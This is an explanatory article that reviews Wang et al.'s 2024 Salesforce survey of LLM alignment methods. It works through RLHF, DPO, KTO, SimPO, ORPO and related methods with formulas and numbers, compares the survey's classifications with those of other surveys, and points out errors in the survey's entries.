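# Wang et al.'s 2024 Salesforce Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques

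## What the survey is and the training method it starts from

*A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, by Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), reviews methods for training large language models (LLMs) to give responses that people prefer. An LLM first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, over trillions of tokens of text. The quality of that text varies, so the model may produce unwanted responses, such as instructions for illegal acts. Wang and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the further training that steers a model toward human wishes. Most of the techniques they cover grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's responses and the model then trains on those judgments.

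Ten authors at the software company Salesforce, led by Zhichao Wang and Bin Bi, posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv on 23 July 2024. They aimed to sort existing methods into categories and explain each paper in enough detail that readers "may not need to read the papers themselves". The survey opens with a short outline of 13 distinctions under four topics: reward model, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimization. Thirteen groups of paper reviews make up most of its length, and the last group covers two studies that compare methods. Seven future directions follow. One is a shared leaderboard for alignment, because the reviewed papers report results on different tasks, and some of those tasks, such as school mathematics, measure reasoning more than alignment. Another is a rule for when to stop repeated rounds of training. The survey has no conclusion, so it gives no overall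 verdict on which methods to use.

By spring 2026 the authors had replaced the text under the same entry with a largely new one, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues. A citation to the entry can refer to either the 2024 or the 2026 text. Neither title page names a journal or conference.

### Earlier and later surveys

Wang and colleagues justify their survey by saying that no comprehensive review of methods for aligning LLMs with human preferences yet existed. Taken literally, that claim is hard to defend. Jiaming Ji and colleagues had posted *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* in October 2023, and Timo Kaufmann and colleagues *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that December. Both have a wider scope. Ji and colleagues cover the alignment of AI systems in general, including governance and ways of checking that a system is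 safe, and training on feedback is only one part of their subject. Kaufmann and colleagues cover RLHF in robotics and control problems as well as language models. *Large Language Models*, a general survey from February 2024, has a brief subsection on alignment that already describes RLHF, the variant that uses AI feedback, and two of the newer methods.

None of these works goes through the methods of early 2024 paper by paper with the formula for each, and the two from 2023 were published too early to do so. The Salesforce survey could fairly have made the narrower claim that it catalogued those methods in technical detail.

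Other surveys soon covered the same topic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) covers many of the same methods and compares measured results. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) covers the classic alignment methods only briefly, on the grounds that comprehensive surveys of them already exist. This suggests how crowded the field had become, but it leaves open how much influence Wang et al.'s survey had. In the 2026 text, the authors name four competing surveys and distinguish their own by its mathematical depth.

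### The RLHF pipeline

The survey's reviews open with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Much of the rest of the survey covers methods that drop, merge or replace one of the training steps.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model later serves as the reference model, which the model should stay close to during further training.

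The next step is to collect preferences. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gives 6 to 36 comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. These comparisons train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer changed to return a single score, r(x, y).

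Labelers supply choices and never scores, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will pick the higher-scored response 73% of the time. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks the higher-scored response and 1.31 if the labeler picks the other one, in which case training pushes on the scores about 2.7 times as strongly.

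Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, which is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also requires preferences to follow a single ranking. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, then A must score two points above C, and the formula predicts that labelers will pick A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores fits a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and Wang and colleagues criticize the model for this. They also object that the loss treats slight and strong preferences alike.

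Pairs from a single ranking overlap heavily, so when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in one training batch prevented this and saved computation.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update, then makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model is only an approximation of the labelers, however, and a policy that pursues its scores without restraint will find responses that exploit its mistakes. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

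maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. If training has made a response 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.02 the response loses 0.06 points of reward. (Wang and colleagues print the optimal policy as equal to the maximum of this expression. It is the policy that attains the maximum, which mathematicians write as "argmax".)

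Ouyang and colleagues trained the final InstructGPT models with a further term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. They call this version PPO-ptx. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. PPO takes more engineering effort than one might expect from those figures, because it keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the starting point for much of the survey, does not need the separate reward model.

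### InstructGPT against Anthropic's assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the AI company Anthropic's version of the same pipeline. Anthropic also fitted a reward model to comparisons and trained against it with PPO, but had no stage in which the model imitates human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues compare the two papers, and their comparison is a good test of whether a reader could skip the originals.

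Wang et al. begin with the labelers. They write that OpenAI filtered its workers by agreement rate and other measures of quality and reached about 76% agreement between labelers, while Anthropic did not filter in this way and saw about 63%. They conclude that filtering matters. The 76% conflicts with their own review of InstructGPT a page earlier, which correctly gives 72.6% for the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% for a separate, held-out group. Ouyang et al. gave a screening test only to the first group, yet the held-out labelers, who came from the same vendors, agreed with one another more often.

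The 63%, by contrast, is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. Bai and colleagues also call the figure poor next to OpenAI's, so the survey was not the first to make this loose comparison. But the tasks differed as well, and the wording of a task can shift agreement by several points. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The two 2022 papers do not support the advice about filtering, which may be sound for other reasons.

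Wang and colleagues report that the optimal value of β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.01 to 0.02 for OpenAI and 0.001 for Anthropic. The OpenAI figure is right. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values, had people rate the results, and found the best ratings around 0.01 and 0.02, with poor ones at both 0 and 2. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 but did not present it as the best value; they wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their policies usually stayed within a KL divergence of 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points of reward, enough to move a Bradley–Terry prediction from 50% to 52.5%. With OpenAI's 0.02, the penalty at that divergence would be 2 points, enough to move the prediction from 50% to 88%. Reporting both values as "optimal" obscures the papers' disagreement about whether the penalty is useful at all.

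Anthropic's experiments do show what the KL penalty is for. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Wang and colleagues report this accurately, but they incorrectly write that reward rose linearly with KL divergence. Bai and colleagues found that it rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

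The last comparison concerns the "alignment tax", the loss of performance on other tasks after alignment training. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI found this tax in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, whereas Anthropic tested seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found a tax on small models but a benefit at 13 and 52 billion. Their account of Anthropic is correct, but OpenAI's InstructGPT came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The error may come from OpenAI's best-known result, that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion model's outputs to those of the 175-billion GPT-3.

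The slip matters because it makes the two papers seem more consistent than they are, as if OpenAI's model incurred the alignment tax because it was small. Ouyang and colleagues' results for all three model sizes suggest the opposite. The table gives the change in score from GPT-3 to the model trained with plain PPO, without the added pretraining term. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Benchmark | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
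|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic, F1) | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation, % correct) | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 |

The largest model lost the most on the first three benchmarks, both in points and as a share of its starting score. PPO-ptx cut this 175-billion-parameter model's losses on SQuADv2 and translation to between 4 and 5 points, but the model still scored 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP. But on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, plain PPO raised the largest model's accuracy by 14 points.

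Model size alone does not determine whether alignment lowers performance. On HellaSwag, the only benchmark in the table that Bai and colleagues also used, their larger models improved, while OpenAI's largest model got worse under plain PPO. Bai and colleagues suggest that their large models may have benefited because the feedback data came from models of 52 billion parameters. Another possible reason is that Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model fell from 27.5 to 15.8 on DROP after that stage alone, before any reinforcement learning.

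## How the survey classifies 33 methods

Wang and colleagues condense their reviews into a table with one row for each of 33 methods and one column for each of 13 distinctions. The table below phrases each distinction as a question, then gives the less common answer, the number of methods with that answer and an example. The last two columns give the survey's answers for DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which trains on single responses that someone has marked as good or bad.

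| Topic | Question | Less common answer | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Does a separate model score responses (explicit), or do the policy's own probabilities supply the score (implicit)? | Explicit: 8, e.g. InstructGPT | Implicit | Implicit |
| | Does each response get its own score (pointwise), or does the model estimate the chance that one response beats another (preference)? | Preference: 4, e.g. Nash learning | Pointwise | Pointwise |
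| | Does the reward apply to the whole response or to each token? | Token: 2, e.g. token-level DPO (TDPO) | Response | Response |
| | Does training use the dataset's preferred responses (positive) or only its rejected ones (negative)? | Negative: 3, e.g. Negating Negatives | Positive | Positive |
| Feedback | Do labelers compare responses (preference) or approve and disapprove of single ones (binary)? | Binary: 2, e.g. direct reward optimization (DRO) | Preference | Binary |
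| | Do people or AI models give the feedback? | AI: 4, e.g. Anthropic's RL from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Human | Human |
| | Does training compare two responses at a time or rank a whole list? | List: 3, e.g. listwise preference optimization (LiPO) | Pair | Blank |
| Reinforcement learning | Does training need a reference model? | No: 6, e.g. simple preference optimization (SimPO) | Yes | Yes |
| | Does the objective correct for the length of responses? | Yes: 2, e.g. regularized DPO (R-DPO) | No | No |
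| | Which divergence keeps the policy near the reference model? | Several: 1, Beyond Reverse KL Divergence | KL | KL |
| | Do the responses come from the current policy (on-policy), or did a model produce them earlier (off-policy)? | On-policy: 6, e.g. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) | Off-policy | Off-policy |
| Optimization | Do new judgments arrive during training (online), or does the dataset stay fixed (offline)? | Online: 4, e.g. self-rewarding language models | Offline | Offline |
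| | Does SFT form a separate stage, or does it merge with preference training? | Merged: 6, e.g. odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | Separate | Separate |

DPO has the most common entry in all 13 columns of the survey's table, so the table is most useful as a list of how each method differs from DPO. But the number of differing entries is a poor measure of how much two methods differ. InstructGPT differs from DPO in two entries, its explicit reward model and its on-policy responses, which represent most of the components of PPO. KTO also differs in two entries, but both result from a single change in the data.

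### What the DPO and KTO rows reveal

The entries that DPO and KTO share describe much of how KTO works. Both calculate an implicit reward for a response, β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which rises as the model being trained makes the response more probable relative to the reference model. They therefore need a reference model, but not a separate reward model or new responses generated during training.

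The entries that differ show what data each method requires. DPO compares the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt. KTO compares the reward of a single response with a reference point, z₀, which approximates the average reward. Training then pushes approved responses above z₀ and disapproved ones below it. Suppose an approved response has a reward of 1.5 and a disapproved one 0.5. DPO uses only the gap of 1, so adding 10 to both rewards would not change its loss. Under KTO, with z₀ held at 0, the same addition would lower the loss on the approved response and raise it on the disapproved one. A developer with only one response per prompt, each rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, could use KTO but not DPO.

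The rows leave out the idea behind KTO's name. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so KTO weights approved and disapproved responses separately. Wang and colleagues report that equal weights worked best on several benchmarks, and they reasonably ask whether the method needs the psychological theory. The weights can also correct for unbalanced data. The total weight on approved responses should be between 1 and 4/3 times the total on disapproved ones. With 1,000 approved and 4,000 disapproved responses, each approved response should count 4 to 5.3 times as much as each disapproved one.

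### Different methods with identical rows

The 33 rows contain only 26 distinct combinations of entries. DPO shares its row with three of its variants:

- DPOP adds a penalty when a preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.
- β-DPO adjusts β for each batch of data.
- sDPO splits the preference data into stages and, after each stage, adopts the newly trained model as the reference model.

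The table has no column for any of these changes. For example, it records whether a method has a reference model, but not whether that model stays the same.

Four more pairs of methods have identical rows. One pair is self-rewarding language models and CRINGE. In the self-rewarding method, a language model writes and grades its own responses, then trains with DPO. CRINGE uses a different loss, which contrasts each token of a rejected response with a likely alternative, and gets its grades from a separate reward function.

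The survey also puts DPO and "DPO: from r to Q" in different rows even though they have the same loss. It separates them because the reward in "DPO: from r to Q" is at the token level. But the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward is already a sum over tokens. The paper behind the "DPO: from r to Q" entry offers a new way to interpret a model trained with DPO, which can help locate the faulty part of a response.

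Four of the columns single out only one or two methods each, and two of those, divergence and length control, miss cases that the survey itself describes. KL divergence gives a different result when measured from the policy to the reference model than when measured the other way. Wang and colleagues explain that DPO uses one direction and TDPO the other, but the table lists both as "KL". They also attribute much of SimPO's success to dividing a response's log-probability by its length. RRHF, which trains on ranked lists, does the same division, but the table lists it as not controlling length.

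The survey reviews two methods that are missing from its table, although Wang and colleagues say that the table covers all the papers they reviewed in detail. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) would have been hard to classify because it uses both explicit and implicit rewards. It draws candidate responses from the SFT model, scores them with an explicit reward model, and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among the current candidates. With β = 0.5, a candidate one point below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance. RSO then trains on the accepted responses with a loss like DPO's, in which the reward is implicit. The other missing method, generalized preference optimization (GPO), is a family of losses that replace the logistic function in DPO with other functions. A family is hard to describe in a single row, although the table does so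 for the paper on divergences by entering "Multiple".

### Entries that conflict with the papers

Some of the survey's entries are wrong. The survey lists InstructGPT as on-policy and Anthropic's assistant as off-policy, but both were trained with PPO, which samples responses from the policy during training, so both are on-policy by the survey's own definition. PPO may reuse a batch for several updates, and the policy then moves slightly away from the one that wrote the responses, but this applies to both systems and the drift seems to be small. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that PPO's limit on the size of updates took effect less than 5% of the time on average. The off-policy entry may reflect Anthropic's experiments with weekly retraining on new human judgments, but the online/offline column already covers those with the entry "Hybrid".

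RLOO is a simpler alternative to PPO that Ahmadian and colleagues tested on language models. It replaces PPO's value model by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing each reward with the average of the others. If three responses earn rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the last is 4.5 above the average of the other two, so training makes it more probable. The first is 3 below the average of the other two, so training makes it less probable.

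RLOO removes the value model, not the reference model as Wang and colleagues state. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also attributes RLOO's memory savings to removing the value model. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the usual KL penalty against the reference model from every reward, and call it "crucial" because the model's writing becomes less coherent without it. The survey's formula for RLOO omits this penalty, which may explain the mistake.

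RLOO's row even contradicts itself, since it lists a KL divergence but no reference model to measure it from. The row for SLiC-HF, an early method that trains on preferences without PPO, has the same combination. SLiC-HF is correctly listed as having no reference model, but the "KL" entry is doubtful because the loss Wang and colleagues give for it keeps the model near the SFT model by training it to imitate a reference response, without calculating any divergence.

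The least accurate row belongs to contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a method for training translation models. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, took about 2,000 sentences for each of ten translation directions. For each sentence they gathered a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA, the model they wanted to improve. Two automatic quality models scored all three. The translation with the highest average became the preferred response, the one with the lowest became the rejected response, and the researchers discarded the third. They then trained ALMA to minimize:

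−log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x)

The first term widens the gap between the preferred and rejected translations, and the second trains the model to imitate the preferred one. Five of the 13 entries do not match this procedure.

| Distinction | Entry in the survey | Procedure in the CPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Negative | Uses preferred and rejected translations |
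| Preference or binary | Blank | Preference |
| Human or AI | Human | AI models scored about 20,000 pairs; people labeled a further 1,000 |
| Pair or list | Blank | Pair |
| Reference model | Yes | No |

The entry "Negative" is partly understandable, because Wang and colleagues define negative methods as those that take only the rejected responses from a dataset and have a language model write the preferred ones. CPO does not quite fit even that definition, because the human translation competes with the other two and can win. The reference-model entry is wrong without a similar justification. Xu and colleagues replaced the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every translation the same probability, so the reference model's terms cancel. The survey's own review of CPO explains this correctly. The entry "Merge" is defensible, since the loss includes an imitation term, although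 ALMA had already been through SFT.

The human/AI column has a wider problem, because the source of feedback depends on the dataset as well as the method. The table labels KTO, ORPO and PAFT (which runs SFT and DPO in parallel and merges the results) "Human", but the experiments that Wang and colleagues describe for all three used preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose judgments came from GPT-4. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists UltraFeedback among datasets generated by language models. If "Human" means only that a method can use human feedback, the label would apply to nearly every method in the table.

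The survey's entry for SPPO, a self-play method, shows a similar confusion about the word "online". In each round the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a small preference model called PairRM estimates how often each would beat the others. Training makes the frequent winners more probable, and the updated policy starts the next round. Wang and colleagues call this update "iterative/online" in their review but classify SPPO as offline. Classifying it that way because PairRM stays fixed, and so adds no new human judgments, would be inconsistent with the entries for CRINGE and the online version of RLHF, which are listed as "Online" although they also score new responses with a model trained beforehand.

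R-DPO appears among the methods that merge SFT with preference training. It is DPO with an added term for the difference in length between the two responses. Neither the loss nor the survey's review contains anything about SFT, so the entry is probably a slip. (The survey's formula also has the wrong sign. The stated objective subtracts α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the response's length, so the loss should add α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside σ. Wang and colleagues subtract it, which would push harder toward preferred responses when they are longer.)

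### Two other classifications

In their survey, posted two months after the Salesforce one, Gao and colleagues divide preference training into four elements: model, data, feedback and algorithm. They treat on-policy versus off-policy as a matter of where the data comes from, and online versus offline as a matter of when the feedback arrives, so they use neither distinction to classify algorithms. DPO, for example, can train on fresh responses whenever an evaluator is available to compare them. Under this scheme, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant have the same algorithm and the same kind of data, but differ in feedback because of the weekly human judgments.

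The survey also uses "online" differently from Gao and colleagues. They call training online if the current policy's responses receive feedback during training, and they count a reward model's score as feedback. InstructGPT would be online under that definition, but the Salesforce table lists it as offline, presumably because people had finished judging responses before reinforcement learning began.

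To compare algorithms, Gao and colleagues write every training update in one form, an average of terms δ · ∇ log π(token). The gradient ∇ log π(token) is the direction that makes a token more probable, and the coefficient δ determines how far to move and whether to move forward or back. A method that imitates good responses and discards bad ones sets δ to zero for the bad ones, whereas DPO makes it negative for rejected responses. The algorithms then fall into groups according to how many responses they need to calculate δ: one, two or a whole list. (Methods that require no training form a separate group.)

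Grouping methods by whether they need paired responses puts KTO with PPO, since both can learn from a single response. In the Salesforce table, however, KTO is closer to DPO, sharing 11 entries with it and only 9 with InstructGPT. The first grouping is useful for deciding what feedback to collect, because KTO does not require pairs. The second is useful for estimating memory, because KTO, like DPO, has a reference model but no reward model.

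Gao and colleagues also classify some methods awkwardly. They discuss ReMax among the methods that need one response, while conceding that it should count as pairwise because it subtracts the reward of a second response. They list CPO's feedback under hand-designed rules, though trained models with about 10 billion parameters each produced the scores.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, by Saksham Sahai Srivastava and Vaneet Aggarwal, stays much closer to the Salesforce scheme. Its main table keeps 12 of the 13 distinctions, omitting only positive versus negative. Eleven methods appear in both tables. Nine have identical entries, and the other two, ORPO and RRHF, differ only in cells that Wang and colleagues left blank. Both tables list InstructGPT as on-policy and Anthropic as off-policy, even though Srivastava and Aggarwal describe PPO as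 on-policy and write that OpenAI and Anthropic both used it. They credit two other surveys as inspiration for their categories, but the close match suggests that the entries come from the 2024 table, directly or through another work.

The two methods Srivastava and Aggarwal add do not fit the old categories well. They mark DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as "Mixed" for all three feedback distinctions. The second method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. They enter its source of feedback as "Verifier", although the original options were only human and AI. They still list RLVR as having an explicit reward model, but explain in the text that it does not rely on a learned one.

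A separate table in the survey lists the main assumption, strengths and limitations of eight approaches. DPO assumes that the best policy can be learned from preference data without a reward model, and it tends to overfit noisy labels. RLVR assumes that a program can check correctness, which restricts it to tasks such as mathematics and code. These entries would help a reader choose a method for a particular task more than the 13 distinctions would, because the distinctions describe how a method works but not when it is likely to fail.

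## How the survey explains and compares DPO, its successors and PPO

DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF, a high reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the reference model, but does so without reinforcement learning. The derivation given by Wang and colleagues starts from the policy that maximizes this objective for a given reward r:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divides by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the higher-reward response a probability of 73% when β = 1 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

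The survey states this result without proof, but it can be proved by solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective, which gives −β · KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, the policy being trained, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

Z(x) is impossible to calculate in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens alone. DPO avoids the sum by writing the reward in terms of the policy:

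r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is identical for both and cancels. DPO then puts the policy in training in the place of π* and minimizes:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

DPO uses the loss that trains the reward model in RLHF, with implicit rewards in place of a separate model's scores. Each training step pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, both with weight β · σ(r_l − r_w), where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

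### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. The table gives an example where β = 0.1 and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model.

| Response | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −20 | −24 | −0.4 |
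| Rejected | −22 | −36 | −1.4 |

Both rewards start at zero, which gives a loss of −log σ(0) = 0.693. After training, the gap between them is 1, and the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313. The loss has more than halved, although the preferred response is now about 55 times less likely than before. This can happen because the same parameters produce both responses, so a step that makes one less likely may also make the other less likely. Wang and colleagues add that a low implicit reward then no longer indicates a poor response.

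The lost probability must go to other responses, as *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also warns. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, construct an extreme case. Their reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second has zero probability, even if the first drops to 0.1 and the unrated third rises to 0.9. PPO cannot reach that policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty for such a shift is large but finite.

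DPOP, or DPO-Positive, adds a penalty for this problem. According to the survey, its creators found that both rewards were especially likely to fall when the two responses differed by a small edit, as "2+2=4" and "2+3=4" do. The survey gives the loss as:

−log σ( r_w − r_l ) + λ · max( 0, log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x) ) )

The penalty is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. In the example it is 4λ. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that DPOP's creators set λ between 5 and 500. With λ = 5, the survey's formula gives a loss of 20.3.

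The survey appears to have misplaced the penalty. *Understanding the Logic* includes it in the same log-ratio as the rest of DPO's loss, so β multiplies it and it sits inside σ. The example then gives −log σ(1 − 0.1 · 5 · 4) = −log σ(−1) = 1.313, almost twice the starting loss, so this version also discourages the change.

The two versions differ in whether the policy can compensate for the penalty. Inside σ, lowering the rejected response's log-probability by another 20, to −56, brings the loss back to 0.313. Outside σ, the penalty of 20 would remain however unlikely the rejected response became. Wang and colleagues write that the term effectively prevents a reduction in the preferred response's reward, which is truer of their formula than of DPOP. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that DPOP's loss still reaches its minimum when the rejected response has zero probability and the preferred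 one has any probability above zero. Rejected responses therefore continue to dominate training, as they do in DPO. (The abbreviation is also ambiguous: *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses "DPOP" for a different method, which penalizes a response generated by the reference model.)

### The survey's other objections to DPO

Wang and colleagues argue that DPO needs new preference data for each new task, while RLHF can reuse its reward model. In their example, a developer has a reward model for English summaries and wants to train on Spanish ones. RLHF could start from the English reward model and new Spanish prompts, but DPO would need bilingual annotators to compare Spanish summaries. They overstate the difference, because the developer could also use the reward model to label pairs of Spanish summaries for DPO. Both methods would work less well if the model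 scored Spanish poorly.

Better evidence supports the objection that DPO is sensitive to distribution shift, a mismatch between the preference data and what the model itself writes. Xu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and then ran DPO on a separate dataset of safety preferences. Only 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, and removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful.

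They also tested iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and the newly trained model becomes the next reference model. Iterative DPO reached 99.7% after two rounds. PPO reached 99.5% from the original Alpaca model, without any of these changes.

The survey's last objection is that DPO's creators tested it mainly on simple tasks: controlling the sentiment of film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. The programming results described below suggest this concern was justified.

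### What IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO change

IPO (identity preference optimization) addresses overfitting. If labelers always prefer the same response in a pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite gap in reward, so DPO keeps widening the gap and the KL penalty loses its force. IPO sets a finite target. If h is the difference between the two log-ratios before multiplication by β, the loss is:

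( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. In the example, h goes from 0 to 10, so the loss is 25 both before and after. However, IPO does not prevent the preferred response from becoming less likely. If its log-probability fell by 4 and the rejected response's fell by 9, h would be 5 and the loss would be zero.

The survey puts a minus sign in front of the square, which would make training drive h as far from the target as possible. *Insights into Alignment*, by Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), has the same minus sign. Wang and colleagues object that IPO's creators tested it only on a basic mathematical example, and they expect that a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels would also prevent overfitting. This is plausible because a loss that assumes 10% of labels are wrong is lowest when the predicted preference is 90%, which corresponds to a finite reward gap of about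 2.2.

Wang and colleagues doubt that KTO needs the psychological theory behind it, since weighting gains and losses equally worked best. But equal weights remove only loss aversion. KTO still measures outcomes from a reference point, and its loss function still flattens far from that point. Both features come from Kahneman and Tversky's theory. Wang and colleagues have a stronger objection to the data. KTO's creators made their "good" and "bad" labels by splitting preference pairs, so they did not test the noisy thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings KTO is meant to use.

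SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as its reward:

−log σ( (α/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (α/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

SimPO bases its reward on the average log-probability per token, so a 20-token response with a log-probability of −24 and a 40-token response with −48 get the same reward. The margin γ encourages a larger gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses but cannot guarantee one. Wang and colleagues note that SimPO's creators did not say which reinforcement learning objective this reward corresponds to. They also worry that the reward could move training away from the original aim of avoiding toxic responses.

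ORPO merges SFT and preference training into one stage, also without a reference model. Its creators had found that SFT on preferred responses made the rejected ones more likely too, since the two often differ only slightly. ORPO therefore adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds are P/(1 − P):

L_SFT − λ log σ( log( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) )

The survey leaves out the logarithm inside σ. Because an odds ratio is always positive, σ would never fall below 0.5, and the added term could not exceed 0.693λ however badly the policy ranked the pair. If the rejected response has 100 times the odds of the preferred one and λ = 1, the term is 4.6 with the logarithm and 0.69 without it. Omitting the logarithm also makes the term push the odds apart about 200 times more weakly.

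Applying each loss to the worked example shows which methods discourage the fall in the preferred response's probability. The SimPO row assumes 20 tokens per response, α = 2 and γ = 0.5. The KTO row adds the losses on the two responses, with weights of 1 and a reference point of zero.

| Method | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| DPOP, penalty inside σ, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
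| IPO | 25 | 25 |
| KTO | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| SimPO | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 20.1 | 24.0 |

ORPO's loss rises because its SFT term directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. KTO's total loss falls, but the part from the preferred response rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

Wang and colleagues make three criticisms of ORPO. It cannot use ordinary SFT datasets, because they contain no rejected responses. It trains the model to imitate the preferred response, which can be unwise because that response may be only the better of two poor ones. In some experiments with Mistral and Llama 3, it also did worse than DPO.

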